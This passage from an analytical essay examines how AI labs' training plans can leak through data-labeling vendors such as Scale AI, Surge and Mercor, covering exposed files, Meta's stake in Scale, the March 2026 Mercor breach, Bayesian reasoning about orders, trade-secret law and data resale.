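A second Surge exposure did involve a named customer. On July 23, 2025, Business Insider described files about Surge's work for Anthropic, which anyone with the link could open on Google Drive. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, Surge was trying to make Anthropic's model sound more human, avoid "offensive" statements and cite documents more accurately. The files included a spreadsheet of websites that annotators could or couldn't use. *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers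 Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI* (Price, 2025) reports more than 120 permitted sites, including Bloomberg, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and ten US universities. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that more than 50 sites were off limits, including Reddit, *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Stanford University.

A rival might have learned from the project's aims, which suggest, if the files were recent, that Anthropic was unhappy with how its model cited documents. The list of websites attracted more attention but was probably less informative, because a vendor's files mix the customer's decisions with the vendor's own, and an outsider can't easily separate them. Tom's Guide guesses that the barred sites raised licensing or copyright concerns, since Reddit had recently sued Anthropic, and a rival's lawyers might have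 taken the list as evidence of Anthropic's legal concerns. But Anthropic said that Surge had made the spreadsheet without its involvement and that it hadn't known the spreadsheet existed. If that is right, the list would reflect Surge's concerns instead.

Rubrics are more precise than guidelines because they put numbers on quality. The rubric for Anna's question gives three points for the August 2027 deadline and one for the $250,000 limit, so a reader can see that this lab cares a lot about warnings the user didn't ask for. A single rubric could reflect one accountant's taste. With several thousand, a rival could work out whether the lab prefers short answers, how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes, and how far it wants the model to go beyond the question. The rival could also train on those rubrics, which would probably matter more to it than learning the lab's preferences.

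### Prompts and unreleased answers

A folder of stumpers lists things the customer's current model can't do. Such failures are hard for outsiders to guess. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (roughly, "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese version of Dzieza's reporting, mentions models that may solve advanced physics exam questions but tell a traveler to change between two rail lines that never meet.

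The vendor can also see when a model's weaknesses shrink. If accountants need an hour to find a tax question that defeats the model in January, and four hours in March, the model has improved, and the vendor knows before any public test shows it. A vendor with several customers could compare their unreleased models field by field, which may be the most valuable knowledge it has. There is no public evidence that a vendor has passed on such a comparison, but a project manager could do so in a brief conversation, without sharing any files.

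The largest documented exposure of project files came from Scale AI in June 2025. Business Insider found that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and in some cases edit. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, summarizes what the reporters saw in 85 documents running to thousands of pages:

- **Google:** at least seven confidential manuals about Bard, its chatbot. They described specific problems, such as difficulty with complex questions, and told annotators how to address them. Scale had tried to hide the customer's identity, but some files still carried Google's branding.
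- **Meta:** labeled audio clips for training a chatbot's speech, and standards for how expressive the speech should be.
- **xAI:** descriptions of at least ten projects. One of them, Project Xylophone, had 700 prompts meant to improve the model's conversation on a wide range of topics.

Google dropped the name Bard in February 2024, so unless Scale kept using the old name, its manuals described weaknesses that were at least sixteen months old, in a model Google had since replaced. A rival could have learned from Meta's files that Meta wanted a more expressive voice, but could reasonably have guessed that anyway. The xAI prompts were more useful because a rival could have trained on them directly. Reporters found these files, but nothing suggests that a competing lab did, so the security failure could have leaked information to a rival but is not known to have done so.

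Scale's files also listed thousands of its annotators with their private email addresses and labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". A rival lab or vendor might have wanted the list more than the manuals, since it would show whom to hire. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing.

Some prompts come from the lab's own users. Katya's second project for Mercor was to rate conversations between a chatbot and real people, many of whom seemed to be practicing their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Anyone who read enough of these conversations would learn where the product was popular and what people used it for.

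Annotators who work for several labs can also compare them. Smith (2025) cites Business Insider's interviews with four people who reviewed chats for Meta through two vendor platforms, Outlier and Alignerr. They said that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies. Four people are too few to establish that Meta was more careless, but they were able to make the comparison using only what they saw in their ordinary work.

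### Experts, volumes and deadlines

The professions a lab hires from are the most obvious clue to its next products. The best-documented case is an OpenAI finance project code-named Mercury. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025), a Bloomberg report from October 2025, is based on internal documents and a person familiar with the work. It reported that more than 100 former investment bankers, from firms including Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, were writing prompts and building financial models in Excel for $150 an hour. The models covered transactions such as restructurings and stock market listings. Each person was expected to deliver one model a week, fix whatever a reviewer criticized, and follow the industry's formatting habits down to margin sizes and italic percentages. They also had early access to the AI that OpenAI was building.

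OpenAI said that third-party suppliers recruit, manage and pay its experts, so at least one vendor probably knew much of this before Bloomberg did. A rival with the same information could have inferred a serious training effort, because a hundred people delivering one financial model a week would produce around 5,000 a year, too many for a test. The formatting rules suggest that OpenAI wanted the AI to produce finished work that a bank could use, since answering a question about finance doesn't require italic percentages. The rival couldn't have learned from the order when a product might appear or whether the training was working. Banking was also an obvious target, and startups were already selling similar tools to banks, so the news would mostly have confirmed what people already suspected.

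Tencent's request for data can be compared with a model it released later. An August 2026 Forbes report described American vendors meeting Chinese labs at a machine learning conference in Seoul. According to *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter that summarizes the report, Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. Three months later, on November 4, Tencent released its Hy4 model.

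Someone who had seen the request would have been right about finance, since Hy4 targets complex financial workflows, according to The Datatech Times' *Tencent open-sources Hy4 model with finance and agentic focus* (2026). Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent restricted the cybersecurity training to "defensive" content to make the model less useful to hackers. A rival who saw "cybersecurity" in the request could easily have expected the opposite. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Hy4 was also Tencent's first model in the series to understand images, which nothing in the reported request suggested. Self-improvement is harder to check because a lab would probably use that data in its own research before customers noticed any effect. The comparison is also loose, since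 Tencent may have wanted some of the data for a later model.

Many orders are less informative than these two because labs hire a wide range of people. 科技迷M lists advertisements for chefs, archivists, private investigators, police sergeants, wildlife conservation scientists and rental-counter clerks. One vendor wanted an expert in the humor of North Americans in their early to mid teens, who could explain jokes clearly and logically with reference to slang and trends. The customer could have been building a companion for teenagers, building a filter that recognizes teenagers in order to protect them, or just trying to make a general chatbot less awkward. Larger orders are more informative because few companies need three hundred accountants, whereas an order for five could be for almost anything.

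A rival should also be able to infer something about release dates from volumes and deadlines. If a lab wants 20,000 graded tax tasks by March 15, it presumably plans to start training on them soon afterwards. The rival would still have to guess how long training and testing will take, and whether the lab will release the result. Annotators notice the rush but don't know what causes it. Chris, a television writer who worked for Mercor, described evening messages urging the team on, then a sudden stop and months without work. When the rush began again, managers threatened to remove slow workers as the deadline approached. The deadline might have been a model launch, or only a date in Mercor's contract. The published accounts of the Scale and Surge files don't mention delivery dates, so there is less evidence for inferring release dates than for inferring products.

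A repeat order suggests that training hasn't fixed something, though a lab may also reorder because the first batch worked well and it wants more. The vendor can often tell which is true by looking at the model's latest answers, but a rival who hears only about the order can't. One of Katya's later projects was nearly identical to her first, except that she also had to write questions that the model got wrong, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. One reading is that the customer's model could already answer the ordinary questions well, and only the hard ones were still worth paying for.

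### What outsiders can work out from hiring

Rivals can learn a good deal from a lab's own job advertisements. None of that counts as a leak through a vendor, because rivals would know it anyway. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) tested how much this method reveals by reading postings for Epoch AI from six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba.

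The postings were often specific. ByteDance wanted someone to use Nvidia's CUDA software to speed up the system that runs its models, so it evidently still relied on Nvidia chips. Another ByteDance posting gave priority to people who knew the Chinese Ascend and Cambricon chips, so the company was also exploring alternatives. MiniMax and DeepSeek were hiring for their own data centers, and Alibaba wanted someone to work on a voice assistant for cars.

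Some of the inferences can be checked. Z.ai's commercial openings were mostly in sales to businesses, while those at MiniMax and Moonshot were mostly in marketing. The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax show that their openings correctly indicated who their customers were. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, while MiniMax earned about 70% from consumer products.

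The job postings didn't show how much computing power any company had, how close ByteDance was to managing without Nvidia, or whether the companies rented computers abroad. A lack of postings was also hard to interpret. DeepSeek had one sales job among 47 postings, but an investment firm backs it, so it may not need many sales. The teams that build Alibaba's and ByteDance's models may leave selling to their parent companies. An advertisement for a robotics researcher shows that a company is interested in robotics, but not whether it has made any progress.

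A lab's order to a labeling vendor can fill some of these gaps, though it reveals nothing about chips. The order gives quantities, and the accompanying prompts and model answers show progress. It is also closer to a product than a researcher's work is. A researcher may spend years on problems that change, while a lab that asks for 300 accountants wants accounting data now.

The public can see only part of a labeling contract. When a vendor advertises for accountants, it doesn't name the customer. There may not even be a customer yet, since vendors like Mindrift may be collecting applicants to help them win a contract. The vendor's staff know whether there is a contract and who the customer is, so their knowledge is much more useful than the advertisement.

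### How far one order should change a rival's mind

Suppose lab B thinks there is a 20% chance that lab A is building an accounting agent, a model that can do a company's books with little supervision. B then learns that A has asked a labeling vendor for 300 accountants. How much B should change its estimate depends on two guesses: how likely A would be to place this order if it were building the agent, say 60%, and how likely if it were not, say 5%.

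It helps to imagine 1,000 labs in A's position. Of these, 200 are building the agent, and 120 of them place the order. The other 800 aren't building it, but 40 of them order accountants anyway. That makes 160 labs with an order, and 120 of them, or 75%, are building the agent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(agent | order) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75

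The ratio between the two guesses determines how far the odds shift. Here the order is twelve times as likely if A is building the agent as if it isn't, so the odds that A is building it move from 4 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favor.

A could make its orders less informative by placing decoys. Suppose it sometimes hired 300 accountants without planning an agent, raising the chance of such an order in that case from 5% to 30%. The order would then be only twice as likely if A were planning an agent as if it weren't, and B's estimate that A was planning one would rise to just 33%. A would have to place a decoy in about a quarter of the cases where it would otherwise have ordered nothing. At $90 an hour, 300 accountants working one 40-hour week cost about $1.1 million before the vendor's fee. A large lab could afford that, and the work would still improve its model's accounting.

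The table shows how the answer changes with B's assumptions. In every row B starts at 20%.

| What B learns | Chance of this if A is building the agent | Chance of this if A isn't | B's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ordered 300 accountants, and labs rarely do so for other reasons | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| A ordered 300 accountants, but labs often buy accounting data for general use | 60% | 20% | 43% |
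| A ordered 300 accountants, but is known to place decoys | 60% | 30% | 33% |
| Someone ordered 300 accountants, and A is one of five labs that might have | 80% | 53% | 28% |
| A ordered no accountants, and B would have heard if it had | 40% | 95% | 10% |

The 5% in the first row is the least certain number. Labs hire from so many professions that a big order for accountants could easily be part of a general effort to improve at office work, so the second row may be more realistic.

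The fourth row shows how much B learns from the customer's name. It assumes that each of the five labs is equally likely to be building an accounting agent and orders independently of the others, with the same 60% and 5% as before. A public advertisement then raises B's estimate of the chance that A is building one from 20% to only 28%. If a vendor's employee adds that the customer is A, the estimate rises to 75%. Vendors therefore have a good reason to use code names, even when everybody can see the advertisement.

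B can also learn from hearing nothing. If it has a reliable contact at the vendor who doesn't mention accountants, it should lower its estimate to about 10% and could move its own people to other work. But this works only if the contact would have known about an order for accountants. Labs spread their orders over several vendors, so a contact at Mercor may miss a large order at Surge.

### How much the knowledge is worth

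Even if B correctly infers that A is buying accounting data for an agent, A may never use the data. Several hundred people were working on Katya's first project when Mercor canceled it. Their work may have gone into a model, or the customer may have lost interest. Labs experiment constantly and many experiments fail, so an order shows what a lab thought worth trying at the time.

A single vendor may also see only part of a lab's plans. If lab A buys its finance data from Mercor and its medical data from Surge, someone at Mercor might conclude that A is focusing only on finance. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, which suggests that no single supplier can see most of its plans, at least for environments. A rival could combine reports from several vendors, but it would have to avoid counting one project twice under two code names.

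The information also goes out of date at different speeds. A list of prompts that stump a lab's model loses most of its value when the lab trains its next model, which may take only a few months. The type of expert a lab hires probably stays informative until the product's release makes the plan public. Rules about tone and refusals may last longer, because a lab has less reason to rewrite them with every model, but a rival can largely discover them by talking to the chatbot.

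Finally, a lab can know what a rival is working on without knowing how to do it. Lab B still has to find and manage its own accountants, check their work, decide what good bookkeeping looks like, build the tasks and write a grader that its model can't exploit.

Whether B gains anything depends on what it would have done otherwise. If B was already going to build an accounting agent because businesses spend so much on accounting, moving from 20% to 75% changes nothing except perhaps its sense of urgency. The news matters more if B had planned to leave accounting until next year, or had to choose between accounting and law. It might then start a few months earlier, or pick law and leave accounting to A.

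## When a vendor is bought, hacked or loses staff to a rival

A vendor has good reason to keep its customers' plans secret, but it can still lose control of them. In June 2025 Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, which was also working for Google, OpenAI and xAI. Scale later sued Mercor, which supplies most of the leading US labs, over documents that an employee had allegedly copied before leaving Scale for Mercor. In March 2026 hackers stole files from Mercor.

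### Meta's stake in Scale AI

On June 12, 2025, Meta and Scale announced that Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead a new "superintelligence" unit at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that Meta's shares carried no votes and that only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees would move to Meta.

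Meta's non-voting shares in Scale don't entitle it to open the files of a Google project. Google had more reason to worry about people such as Wang, who had run Scale for years and presumably knew what each large customer was buying. As a director, he would also keep seeing at least some of Scale's plans.

Scale responded on June 18 with a blog post, *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). The company promised that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information, and would face the same restrictions as any other customer. Wang would stay out of daily operations, and directors would recuse themselves where a conflict arose. Two weeks later, interim chief executive Jason Droege repeated that Meta had "no preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses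 Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025).

The promises were specific, but they mostly concerned files and future meetings, and Wang couldn't forget what he already knew. Scale pointed out in its post that he still had a duty to keep that knowledge confidential, but customers couldn't check whether he did. It also said it kept each customer's data securely isolated, which was harder to believe after reporters found, the same month, that anyone with a link could open some of its project files.

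Google was Scale's largest customer. It paid Scale $150 million in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025), citing Reuters, reports that Google moved to cut ties within hours of the announcement of Meta's investment and had already talked to other vendors. The 2024 payment was between 11% and 17% of Scale's revenue that year, depending on which of the two published totals is right. Three annotators on xAI's Project Xylophone said their work had also stopped.

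OpenAI's departure is harder to attribute to the deal. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, first signaled that it would stay: "We don’t want to ice the ecosystem because acquisitions are going to happen." Within days, Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* that OpenAI was leaving. A spokesperson said that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI was already winding the work down. Over the previous six to twelve months, OpenAI had concluded that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide.

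OpenAI had a motive to say this, since it avoided accusing anyone. But Forbes had also reported that the wind-down had been under way for months, and Metz's source said that OpenAI was relying more on newer vendors such as Mercor. The deal probably hastened a split that had already begun. Google is the clearer example of a customer that left because of Meta.

### Did Meta learn anything?

There is no public evidence that Meta received a rival's information through Scale. Google made its decision within hours of Meta taking its stake, when Meta could hardly have learned much, so Google was responding to the possibility of a leak rather than to an actual one.

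Leaving a vendor over a possible leak can be rational. Suppose Google would lose $20 million to delays by moving its projects to other vendors, and $500 million from a serious leak to Meta. Leaving would then be worthwhile if Google thought the chance of such a leak was above 4%. Those numbers are made up, but moving was in fact fairly easy because several vendors were eager for the work.

Those vendors also had an interest in spreading the fear. Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, told Perrigo (2025), in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*, that demand "tripled overnight". He compared the deal to letting a carmaker's competitors walk through its factory. Turing's chief executive said his company had added $50 million in potential contracts in two weeks, because labs needed "truly neutral partners". A Scale spokesperson accused smaller competitors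 of promoting false claims. Everyone Perrigo quotes by name was selling data, and the labs he contacted declined to comment or didn't reply.

Meta could still have learned something, despite the lack of evidence. Suppose Wang remembered that Google was buying a lot of legal data, and Meta ordered some that autumn. Google would see nothing suspicious, because Meta could easily have had the same idea. Insiders told Perrigo that the labs all tend to arrive at the same strategies eventually, and that a secret mainly keeps a lab in the lead for longer. If so, a leak would have let Meta do something a few months earlier, which is almost impossible to detect from outside.

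The information Meta could have obtained was also limited. Most of Scale's contracts required it to delete a customer's data when a project ended, according to Nguyen, so many old files should have been gone. Lord estimated that each leading lab was spending around $1 billion a year on human data. If that was true of Google, Scale was supplying about a fifth of Google's human data and would have seen only part of its work.

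### Scale since the deal

In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff. CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta’s $14.8B Investment* cites Business Insider's reporting that large customers had halted projects after the deal and that Scale faced questions about how it secured training documents. Some customers may therefore have left because of the exposed files, regardless of Meta's investment.

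Scale has since turned toward building AI applications for businesses and governments. In July 2026 it hired Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company expected applications to overtake data within 18 months. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which works with AI labs.

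Scale still had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026 and was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue for the year. It says it is still investing in data for labs. Faisal names OpenAI and Google among the labs that the frontier team helps, though this may describe past customers. If it is current, their break with Scale was less complete than it looked in 2025. Faisal also points out that the biggest labs are doing more data work themselves, so Scale might have lost some of this business even if Meta had never invested.

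### The theft of Mercor's files

Attackers got into Mercor's systems in March 2026 through malicious updates to LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor told its staff on March 31 that the incident had also affected thousands of other organizations.

*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, a 2026 repost of WIRED's reporting, attributes the malicious updates to a group called TeamPCP. Someone using the name of Lapsus$, a well-known older hacking group, then offered to sell what they said were Mercor's files. The offer listed a database of more than 200 gigabytes, nearly a terabyte of source code, and three terabytes of video and other material. Researchers think the attacker was probably TeamPCP or someone connected to it. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security firm Recorded Future, described TeamPCP as "definitely financially motivated"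 and saw nothing linking the offer to the original Lapsus$. Social Media Today, citing TechCrunch, reports that the hackers also shared Slack messages, data from a ticketing system, and videos that allegedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI.

Much of this seems to concern Mercor's workers or its own software. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) mentions biometrics and computer screenshots. The harm to the people involved could last, because they can't change their face or voice as they could a password.

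The size of the theft is a poor guide to the harm to labs. A prompt with its rubric might take up ten kilobytes, so 20,000 of them would fit in 200 megabytes, a thousandth of the database on offer. A lab could lose a year of expert work in a file too small to notice among terabytes of interview videos, or lose nothing if its material was stored elsewhere.

The same record can contain both workers' personal data and information about a lab's work. A screenshot of an annotator's computer may show her email and, if she was working at the time, the lab's prompt, the model's answer and part of the guidelines. Slack messages contain workers' names and complaints, along with managers' explanations of what the customer wants.

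### How the labs responded

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, and Mercor didn't tell them exactly why. One of these projects was Chordus, which taught models to check their answers against several internet sources. Meta's rivals could therefore learn something about its training from the news coverage, even if they never saw the stolen files.

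OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated how its training data might have been exposed, and said the incident didn't affect its users' data. Anthropic declined to comment, according to a press report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also investigating.

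Meta's pause was apparently still in place in July, when 茄子 wrote that the work had not resumed, though this account relied on WIRED's reporting and may have been out of date. According to the headline of *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026), Mercor lost Meta as a client because of the breach. Neither company appears to have announced since then that the work has resumed.

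WIRED's reporters couldn't establish whether the exposed data would meaningfully help a competitor, and no public evidence has since shown that a rival lab obtained or used it. The thieves may have taken nothing useful to a lab, or a lab may have secretly bought the files. But a company that reused thousands of stolen rubrics would need many of its own people to keep quiet about where they came from.

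The lawsuits are about the workers. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in the Northern District of California in April, all filed by contractors, and the OECD's page gives a total of at least seven. One covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web. A case in Texas also names the company behind LiteLLM and a compliance firm called Delve, according to compliancehub.wiki.

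Besides suing over the breach, some plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with customers, and that it trained customers' models on material that other companies might own. If that last allegation is right, some labs may have received other companies' secrets through ordinary deliveries from Mercor. Mercor strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits. There doesn't appear to have been a ruling or settlement yet.

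The breach doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to Mercor's business. Its revenue rose sharply in 2026, and the funding round that Foody announced in November doubled its valuation from a year earlier. Scale, by contrast, lost its largest customer over a leak that may not have happened.

One likely reason is that a customer gains less by leaving after a theft. Google could keep future information from a vendor that Meta half owned, but OpenAI couldn't recover stolen files by leaving Mercor. OpenAI would also have had to find a less vulnerable vendor, and an attack that hit thousands of organizations doesn't suggest that Mercor was unusually careless. Leaving may have been easier for Meta than for others because it already owned half of another vendor.

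### Scale's lawsuit against Mercor

Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling in San Francisco federal court on September 3, 2025. Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, had joined Mercor the month before. According to Bloomberg's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025), Scale alleged that Ling downloaded more than 100 documents, including customer strategies, to a personal Google Drive while he was in contact with Mercor. Scale also alleged that he met Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, while still working at Scale, and that other Mercor employees discussed Scale's products and strategy with him. The complaint described the documents as "a roadmap for unfairly competing with Scale" (Eslinger, *AI Co. Sues Rival, Ex-Exec Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*, 2025).

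Mercor didn't deny that Ling had the files. In its statement in TechCrunch's *Scale AI is suing a former employee and rival Mercor*, the company said Ling had told it about old documents in his personal drive, which it had never opened. Mercor said it had offered six days earlier to have him destroy them and was waiting for Scale's answer. It also said it had hired many people from Scale but had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. These accounts date from the first days of the case and include no court finding about who was right.

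Even if all of Scale's claims were true, it isn't clear that any lab suffered a leak. The documents included strategies concerning a large customer, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Suppose they showed that this customer was unhappy with Scale's programming data and wanted to spend more on finance data. Mercor could use that to offer the customer a better deal, which would hurt Scale but not the customer. The customer would lose something only if Mercor used the information in its work for another lab, for example by suggesting that the other lab buy finance data too.

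Most staff moves between vendors involve no copied files. Within a week of the Meta deal, several Scale employees had signed contracts with two rival data companies, according to people who spoke to Perrigo. Scale's layoffs in July 2025 and December 2026 left more experienced people looking for work. Many of them presumably know which labs were buying what, and other vendors and the labs themselves are most likely to value their experience. Project managers could reveal the most, because they may see a lab's whole order while each annotator sees only a few tasks.

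### What trade-secret law requires

Scale relied on trade-secret law, which is also a lab's main legal protection besides its contracts. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, as long as its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A company breaks the law if it acquires such a secret by means such as theft or bribery, or if it uses one when it knows, or should know, that someone broke a duty of confidence to pass it on.

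A lab's unpublished rubrics would probably meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the lab has to give its secrets to a vendor, which shows parts of them to hundreds or thousands of contractors.

However, courts don't expect perfect secrecy. In *Rockwell v. DEV Industries* (1991), Rockwell, which made printing presses, had given drawings of its parts to outside manufacturers, who signed confidentiality agreements but often kept the drawings afterwards. About a hundred of the drawings ended up with a competitor where two former Rockwell employees worked. A lower court threw the case out because it found that Rockwell had been too careless, but a federal appeals court revived it. The appeals court reasoned that precautions cost money, so whether a company took reasonable ones depends on what more it could have done and at what cost.

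Labs are in much the same position as Rockwell. Confidentiality agreements for every annotator, code names, restricted access and deletion clauses would help a lab show that it had been reasonable. Ignoring a known problem would hurt its case. For example, a lab that learned in June 2025 that its vendor was using openly shared documents, and kept sending it files for another year without asking for changes, would have to explain why that was reasonable.

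Accidental exposure doesn't automatically end trade secret protection. In a 2004 case about software for copying DVDs, a California appeals court said that a secret can survive online publication if it is so obscure or brief that competitors don't generally learn of it. A manual that only a few people opened through a Google Docs link might still be a secret. If hackers had copied it all over the internet, it probably wouldn't be, though the lab could still sue the thieves.

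### Know-how in people's heads

Courts in several states have treated memorized customer information as a trade secret, since otherwise people could escape liability by memorizing secrets instead of copying them. But employees are allowed to take their general skill and experience to a new job, and it is often hard to distinguish these from a customer's secrets.

If a project manager leaves Surge for Mercor after a year on lab A's tax project, she is not allowed to tell her new colleagues that A's model fails on questions about depreciation, or how many points A gives for an unprompted warning. She can use her skill at noticing when an accountant has pasted in a chatbot's answer. She may also know that accountants write better rubrics if they solve the problem themselves first. That might be A's secret if A's researchers discovered it and told her in confidence. If she noticed it herself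 after reading hundreds of bad rubrics, it is more likely to count as part of her own experience, though that could also depend on her contract.

A court is also unlikely to stop her from taking the job. Almost no agreements not to work for a competitor are enforceable in California, where Scale, Mercor, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The federal act allows a judge to put conditions on someone's new job, but they must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret and "not merely on the information the person knows".

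Lawsuits about departing employees therefore tend to depend on files. A court can examine a hundred documents in a personal Google Drive, but a conversation over lunch leaves no record. The law works best against careless employees who keep files and worst against those who take only what they remember, even if the latter do more damage.

Trade-secret law lets a lab draw conclusions from a vendor's advertisements or prices, but forbids it to buy Mercor's stolen files, since the buyer would know they were stolen. A large US lab would risk lawsuits and possibly criminal charges for data that might already be out of date. A lab in another country may have less to fear from an American court. Disputes about know-how could also become harder to pursue in American courts as vendors look for customers abroad. Mercor is doing so in Asia, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion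 as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Which leaks a lab would notice

The three cases differ a lot in what a rival could get, and in whether the lab that lost it would ever know.

| What happens to the vendor | What a rival could get | How quickly | Whether the lab finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival buys a stake | What executives who change jobs remember, and files if the vendor breaks its promises | From their first day in the new job | It hears about the deal immediately, but may never hear about a leak |
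| Hackers steal its files | Prompts, rubrics and messages, some of which the rival could train on | Within days, if the files are for sale | Usually, once the vendor or the thieves announce it, but not who bought copies |
| An employee joins another vendor or a lab | Customers' priorities and working methods, and whole documents if the employee copied them | Over weeks or months, as the subject comes up at work | Rarely, unless the vendor's records show a large download |

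The public record is probably misleading about how often vendors are bought, hacked or lose staff to rivals. A $14.3 billion investment makes the news, and thieves have to advertise files they want to sell, but project managers change jobs all the time without news coverage. Information probably passes through departing staff more often than through hacks, although each departure gives away much less than a stolen archive would.

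Deleting a project's files when it ends limits what hackers or a departing employee can take and requires very little from the lab, but people will still remember what they worked on. Dividing orders among several managers or vendors limits how much each of them can remember, though someone then has to keep their standards consistent.

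## When vendors sell the same data or know-how to several labs

A vendor that has written 1,000 tax tasks for one lab can sell them to a second lab at almost no extra cost. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to annotators, so if it charged $1 million for the tasks, it would keep about $330,000. If it then sold the same files to another lab for half the price, it would keep nearly $500,000, more than it made on the first sale. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin, roughly the share of revenue left after paying annotators, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Reselling would be one way to reach those margins, though selling more to ordinary businesses might be another.

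### When reuse is a leak

Suppose Anna's question about selling her condo was part of an order from lab A. The vendor could reuse that work for lab B in several ways:

| What the vendor sells to B | Example | Is it a leak? |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | The file containing Anna's question and its rubric | Yes, because A ordered it |
| A variant | A question about Ben, who left his cottage in March 2025 and has a different deadline | Usually, because B gets the idea that made Anna's question hard |
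| A rubric style or quality system | Extra points for warnings the user didn't ask for, or a method of catching chatbot-written answers | Only if the vendor learned it from A |
| General skill | Knowing which accountants are reliable | No |

Vendors also create datasets at their own expense and offer them to all labs. Selling the same dataset to two labs reveals no secrets about either, except perhaps that they bought it. Forbes described standardized datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers in its August 2026 investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The newsletter Roko's Basilisk describes such a dataset as "built for one lab and then resold", which would be a leak, but this seems to be the newsletter's own interpretation of the Forbes report. Elsewhere, the newsletter gives a milder account, saying that vendors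 develop methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic and then use them to produce a standard package. This is a leak only if the methods came from the labs.

Variants are harder to judge. The question about Ben has new wording, but the vendor knew it was worth writing only because A's model had missed Anna's deadline. How much B gains depends on how similar its model is to A's. In trial-and-error training, a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because no attempt is better than another. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches around 70%. If A's model passes Ben's question 5% of the time, a much weaker model may never pass it and a much stronger one may always pass it. Reused tasks are so most useful to labs whose models are closest to A's, and these are often the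 rivals A worries about most.

Whether a vendor can resell an environment without leaking a lab's work depends largely on who designed which part. The data consultant Sean Cai explains in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that some labs bring their own environments and ask vendors only for rubrics, graders and reasoning traces that fit the lab's specification. If a vendor works this way for lab A and later builds lab B an environment with the same layout, it is passing on A's design. A vendor that designed the whole environment itself and only sold A a copy may be free to sell another.

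### What a contract can forbid

An exclusive contract at least stops a vendor from selling the same files to anyone else. Labs keep their contracts with vendors private, but exclusive ones seem to be common for environments. Kourabi and Patel write that most of the startups they counted keep their environments private and supply them to labs under exclusive contracts. They also write that Anthropic often offers an exclusive contract when it becomes a new company's first customer.

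A contract that covers variants is harder to write because it has to specify how different Ben's question must be from Anna's. Copyright law doesn't help much. It protects the wording of a question and its rubric, but anyone may test whether a model warns people about a tax deadline. A lab can do better by forbidding the vendor to use the lab's guidelines, its model's answers or its list of failures in work for other customers. The vendor could still write tax questions for B, but would have to find out for itself which ones are hard.

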